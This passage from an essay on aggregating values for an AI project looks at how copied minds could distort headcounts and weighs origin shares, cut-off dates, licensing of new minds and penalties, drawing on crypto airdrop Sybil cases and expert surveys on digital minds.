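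A copier who blocked everything would also mislead the designers. According to Arbital, if people's wishes don't cohere on anything, the designers have probably chosen a bad way of extrapolating people and should think again. Here they would be rethinking the extrapolation when the fault lay in the membership rule. Arbital adds that a project shouldn't need a dozen attempts, because the version that finally passes is likely to have flaws nobody has noticed.

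Bargaining might resolve a deadlock, but it is not safe if failed bargaining leads to the dictator lottery that Thomas Cederborg objected to. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that choosing a random dictator is not false-name-proof, because someone with many identities has more chances of being chosen.

Suppose the copier sincerely wants to make life hell for everyone outside its line, and hell is again 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the copier's line has *m* members, the lottery is worth

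(1,099 − 100*m*)/(1,099 + *m*)

to each of the others, where 1 is the best future and 0 is nothing. With no copies, it is worth 0.91. They would therefore accept a deal that gave them 91% of the best future, and the copier could demand the rest. Each of the first ten copies lowers the value by about 0.09. With ten copies, the lottery is worth slightly less than nothing, and the others would do better to give up everything in return for a promise of no harm. The copier needs 9,000 copies to hold 89.1% of the votes, but only ten to take the whole future from people who bargain under the threat of this lottery.

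If the AI instead shut down safely whenever bargaining failed, extra copies would no longer make failure more frightening. But they could still distort the bargain. If the parties divided the gains equally among themselves, the copier's line would receive 89.1% of them. The drafter would therefore still have to decide how many seats that line gets in the bargain.

### Why these rules can't spare real majorities

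Another register might hold 9,001 people, all born separately, who want to abolish slavery and 1,099 who want to keep it. An AI that considers only what each voter wants cannot tell this case from the copier's creed, because the votes split the same way. In both cases, the unanimity rule leads to a coin flip, a discount for similar aims reduces the larger group's weight, and a 90% agreement requirement blocks the larger group.

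No formula can avoid this, because a rule that gives different results for the two registers has to use some fact about the voters besides their wishes. The relevant fact is that only one of the two groups came from a single person. Once the AI knows this, it can give each original person one share and let a majority of shares decide, in which case the copier loses and the abolitionists win.

The supermajority rule still protects against mistakes in tracing origins. If a drafter believes undetected fakes hold at most 2% of the weight, requiring 51% instead of a bare majority would stop the fakes from tipping a decision. The genuine members could still make any change that about 52% of them wanted, even if every fake opposed it.

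## Fixing the date of the count and limiting the making of copies

A simple headcount would be safe if nobody could add copies to it. Before the count, a drafter can try to ensure this by closing the list of members on a date before the copying began, or by controlling who may make new minds so that nobody can produce 9,000 supporters.

### Choosing a cut-off date

Suppose the AI counts only people who existed two years ago, before anyone in the test case had made a copy. The list includes the 1,000 living humans and the 100 people who now survive as single uploads, so each of the 1,100 members has 0.09% of the weight. The copies all remember being the copier on that date, but together they have only the copier's one place, which they could divide like an origin share.

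On this register, counting as of a past date gives every line the same weight as origin shares do, and it is harder to cheat. Under origin shares, the copier could pass its copies off as 9,000 people who had died. With a closed list, an impostor has to impersonate a particular person already on it. Old records are also more trustworthy if they date from a time when nobody had a reason to falsify them.

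Counting people as of a past date can also remove an incentive to murder. One reader of Wei Dai's story about Dr. Evil observed that he could kill everyone who disagreed with him instead of making copies. That would work if the AI counted only people alive on the day it ran. If it extrapolated everyone on a list fixed at the earlier date, including those who had since died, he would gain nothing by killing them, provided enough evidence of their minds survived.

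A fixed date excludes everyone who comes into being after it. A child born last year would be left off the closed list, even though she would have a full origin share. At roughly 130 million births a year, a date 20 years before the count would leave out about 2.6 billion people, the oldest of them already adults. These people will live in the future that the AI shapes, and Yudkowsky gave that as one of his reasons for including existing humans.

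An announced future date would include more of these people, but it would also start a race to copy. In the earlier example, there are 20,000 units of hardware, each able to run one mind, and the copier owns 9,000 of them. If everyone fills their hardware with copies before the deadline, there will be 21,000 minds, and the copier's line will have 9,001 of them, or 42.9%. The headcount would then weight people by how much hardware they own. After the deadline, the owners would have no use for copies they had made only to be counted. If the dead keep their votes, as they must to make murder pointless, the owners could delete those copies without losing any votes.

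A deadline can also give someone a majority by accident. Another reader imagined a scientist who splits into trillions of branches to test hypotheses and merges them once one branch finds the answer. If the deadline fell before the merge, he would dominate the count.

A secret date prevents a last-minute rush, but people who expect a count will make copies early and wait. If the date could fall on any day in the next ten years, copies that run for one year have a one in ten chance of being counted, and copies that earn enough to cover their running costs can wait all ten. Whoever chooses the date could also tell friends in advance. One reader suggested carrying out CEV in secret to defeat Dr. Evil, then admitted that, as a member of the public, they would distrust any organisation that did so. Drawing the date by public lottery after the ten years were over would remove the insiders' advantage,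 but people would still have a reason to make copies early.

### Snapshots in token distributions

Cryptocurrency projects have tried secret dates many times. To attract users, a project may give away tokens in an "airdrop". It decides who qualifies by taking a snapshot, a record of every account at a chosen moment. The Block's *Optimism cracks down on airdrop farmers, removing 17,000 addresses* explains that people who suspect a giveaway is coming open many accounts and use the service from each.

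Linea, a network built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, confirmed its final snapshot only after taking it, according to The Block's *Linea confirms snapshot was taken for upcoming token airdrop*. It still had to deal with many suspected Sybil accounts. Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* describes how the analytics firm Nansen checked 1,297,203 addresses whose owners had already passed a proof-of-humanity test. Nansen's first criteria flagged 654,443 of them, just over half. Because honest users often have several accounts, Nansen then relaxed the criteria to catch mainly large operations, typically with around 20 linked accounts, but still removed 516,960 addresses, or 39.9%.

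Rinecker (2025), in *Linea Updates Sybil List After Reviewing Appeals, Removes 3.5K False Positives*, reports that Linea reversed 3,500 of those removals on appeal. That is 0.7% of the removals, but it includes only addresses whose owners appealed and won, so the true number of mistaken removals was probably higher.

Other users say they had no chance to appeal. In the forum post *Restoring Justice for Affected Linea Users After the AdsPower Hack*, a user complains that Linea blocked another 13,586 addresses after reviewing the appeals. The user believes most of these belonged to victims of a hacker who broke into their accounts in January 2025 and linked them to the hacker's own, making them look like one person's. Other forum members replied that the victims were cheats themselves, because the hacker had got in through software that helps people run many accounts at once. The final list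 had 749,662 addresses, according to Linea's *FAQs*, after Linea also excluded those below a minimum level of activity.

The snapshot determined which accounts Linea had to consider, but Nansen judged that two in five of them belonged to large-scale cheats. Keeping the date secret had not deterred them, because they expected a snapshot sooner or later. The date of the count for a value target should therefore fall before anyone has a reason to prepare for it. The target would also need a much stricter threshold than Nansen's, because even someone with a dozen copied minds would have twelve times the influence of a person with one mind.

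### If 2000, why not 1900?

Wei Dai doubted that anyone could justify a particular past date. If the AI counts the population of the year 2000, it rewards groups that had grown faster than others since 1900, which seems to be a reason to choose 1900 instead. The same argument then applies to every earlier century. And if those groups could fairly gain influence by having more children, Wei Dai saw no clear reason why Dr. Evil couldn't gain it by making more copies.

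No date is neutral, because the choice would change each group's share of the count. Africans, for example, were roughly 8% of the world's people in 1900, 13% in 2000 and 19% in 2025.

But people need to agree on a date more than they need a deep justification for it. Countries close their electoral rolls on a particular day before an election, and nobody thinks the day is morally important. The easiest date to agree on is the day of the agreement, as long as nobody has made copies yet, because everyone who could object is then on the list. A date of 2000 would leave out everyone now under about 26, and a date of 1900 would leave out everyone alive. Everyone could accept the day of the agreement as a cutoff, though this doesn't prove that past population growth was fairer than copying.

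People find it much harder to agree on a rule once they know who has lost under it. Starknet, another network built on Ethereum, gave tokens to ordinary users only if they had held at least 0.005 ether, worth about $10, on a certain date. Ofir (2024) recalls in *Airdrop Reflections* that angry criticism of this condition lasted for months. Ofir accepts that some deserving users received little or nothing, but argues that any other test would have produced different mistakes.

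A list for a value target would also lose support as the people it left out grew up. By 2045, a list from 2026 would exclude everyone under 19. If people expected the project to give in and choose a later date, they would have a reason to make copies before then. The drafter should decide at the outset how later people can join. Giving an origin share to each child born after the date would include them without rewarding anyone for making copies.

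### Licensing new minds

Bostrom and Shulman argued that mass-produced minds would require either changing "one person, one vote" or regulating the creation of such minds. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) similarly warns that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Origin shares change the voting rule, whereas regulation keeps votes equal and controls how many voters anyone can make, so no existing mind has to accept a lower weight.

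To test whether such controls would be fair to digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. At one every five minutes, a household could have more than 100,000 children in a year. Some people would have children they couldn't support and would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would limit how fast people could reproduce. By the test they applied to human clones' votes, similar limits may therefore be acceptable for digital minds. The state could require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or issue reproductive permits under a quota.

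A bond would protect the new minds better than it would protect everyone else's votes. The copier already owns a machine for each of its copies, so it could easily guarantee their upkeep. Its lineage would still make up 89.1% of the minds on the register.

Permits would do more, but only if people couldn't sell them. Suppose each of the 1,100 original persons may make one copy. If only the copier does so, its line has 2 of 1,101 minds, or 0.2%. If the copier buys everyone else's permit, its line has 1,101 of 2,200, a bare majority.

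Regulation has other purposes besides protecting votes. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a universal basic income would soon become unaffordable without limits on reproduction, and that firms making minds for profit may lack a parent's concern for them. The main objection is that a state imposing such limits on humans would infringe their freedom to have children. The garden-debris example answers this well by suggesting that we can allow that freedom partly because children take so long to make.

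A more worrying problem is that a government with the sole power to make minds could create voters loyal to itself, which is what it forbids others to do. Shulman and Bostrom even suggest that society might protect humans by creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the existing arrangement. This might be a good cause, but it would still involve creating minds to influence the outcome, as someone who copies themselves for extra votes does.

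### Inspecting private computers

Someone could run unlicensed copies on any sufficiently powerful computer. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society needs to be able to govern what happens on all such hardware, including by monitoring privately owned machines. To limit the intrusion, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the machine, report whether anything criminal was happening, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so anyone could check how it worked.

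This could protect privacy better than an ordinary search if owners could be sure that the inspector was running the published code. But Bostrom and Shulman also note that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. A copier might not need to run the copies before the count. Dr. Evil kept his in an archive, and an encrypted archive looks much like any other encrypted file.

The inspectors might be persons too. If a separate copy of the inspector examined each of the 20,000 machines on the same day, there would be about twice as many inspectors as other minds, and a headcount taken that day would give them a controlling majority.

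Regulation of copying would fail if even one large copier in any country escaped the authorities, so a drafter should treat it as a backup to a rule that gives copies no extra weight.

### Whom a penalty hurts

Penalties are simple when the extra members are only accounts, because cancelling a fake account wrongs nobody. In 2024 LayerZero, whose software connects different blockchains, offered an amnesty before distributing its token. Under the terms in LayerZero's *Addressing Sybil Activity*, cheats who reported themselves within 14 days could keep 15% of their tokens, while those who stayed silent risked getting nothing. LayerZero first identified more than 2 million suspect addresses, then cut the list to about 800,000 to spare honest users, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*. When it began rewarding people for reporting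 others, it received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours, according to the news site ForkLog. An honest user who loses tokens this way does have a real complaint.

LayerZero's amnesty would fail against the copier. If each of the 9,001 members of the copier's line kept 15% of a unit, the line would have 1,350 units, or 55% of the total, and everyone else would have 1,099.

Harsher penalties would hurt the wrong people. If the copies are persons, deleting them would kill 9,000 people for the way they came into existence. Disenfranchising them would be less cruel but would still punish people who had no choice about being made. They may remember deciding to make copies, but one person's decision hardly justifies punishing 9,000 others. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to reduce the political power of illegally made copies has the same fault, because it could treat two otherwise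 identical copies differently when their maker had a permit for only one of them.

Fining the copier would be fairer, but the copies need the copier's machines to stay alive, so a court would have to be careful about what it took. It could transfer the machines to the copies. Punishment might not deter a zealot, who might gladly give up wealth or freedom for the creed. Bostrom and Shulman foresee this difficulty with minds that would sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and suggest that sanctions might have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators instead. In a value target, penalising the goal would mean giving the creed less weight, which would also punish believers who had never copied anyone.

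### Threatening copiers in advance

One reader of the Dr. Evil story suggested that the AI commit itself to killing all the copies of anyone who made a trillion of them. The reader hoped that people who understood the AI's design would then not make the copies, so the AI would never have to carry out the threat.

Another reader asked whose values would make this commitment a good one. If the AI takes its values from everyone in the count, and Dr. Evil's copies have 99% of the weight, the AI has no reason to kill them. The project would therefore have to build in the threat as a fixed rule that no extrapolated wish could override.

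The threat would also deter only copiers who knew about it, believed it and cared what happened to their copies. The scientist who split himself to solve a problem might never have heard of it. An enemy could use the threat against someone by stealing and copying their file, much as the hacker may have made honest Linea users look like cheats. If the threat deterred 99 copiers out of 100 and the last one made 9,000 copies, the AI would have to kill 9,000 people or show that its threats were empty.

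The project would do better to announce that copies will add no weight. A copier who believes this has nothing to gain, and if a copier doesn't believe it, the AI can keep its word without killing anyone. The announcement alone wouldn't penalize copying, so some people might still try it in the hope of going undetected. Penalizing the copier personally would give them a reason not to.

### How much time there is

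These rules will be easiest to agree on before anyone has copies they want counted. MacAskill argues that some agreements about sharing power are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up technological progress, and he recommends starting early on designing institutions for the rights of digital beings.

*Futures with Digital Minds* gives some idea of how long that leaves. In February and March 2025, it asked 67 experts when someone would create a computer system with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Their median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The experts differed widely. For 2040, the median was 15% among the seven professional forecasters and 50% among the AI research and policy experts. The sample probably included too many people who think digital minds are likely or important,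 so these dates may be too early. But the report also cites a larger survey in which AI researchers and the US public both put the chance at 50% by 2050.

Digital minds could multiply quickly once the first one exists, because the computers that trained it could immediately run many copies. The survey asked participants to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median participant expected digital minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of 1,000 humans within a year, a million within two years, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. If the growth rate were constant between years five and ten, their capacity would match that of the world's 8.2 billion people after about six and a half years.

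Participants thought machine-learning systems were more likely than brain simulations to be the first digital minds. Developers may therefore be able to copy minds of their own design well before anyone can copy a person. A cut-off date chosen now would come before the first human copies but might not come before the first digital minds, since the median participant gave a 4.5% chance that one would exist by 2025. If the list admitted every mind that existed on the date, a developer could later claim places for millions of instances that were running then. Any agreement on a date therefore has to specify which kinds of mind the list covers.

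Digital minds may exist long before they have political rights. The median participant expected that ten years after the first digital mind, only 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds. During that decade, digital minds might be in more danger of being excluded than humans would be of being outvoted.

A pause would allow more time to settle the rules. Leaving enforcement aside, only 8 of 65 participants thought a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be bad. One objection is that computing power would keep growing during the pause, so developers could create enormous numbers of minds as soon as it ended. An announced cut-off date has a similar fault, because copiers would know when to be ready. A moratorium would be safer if it ended only once permits and a rule for weighting copies were in force.
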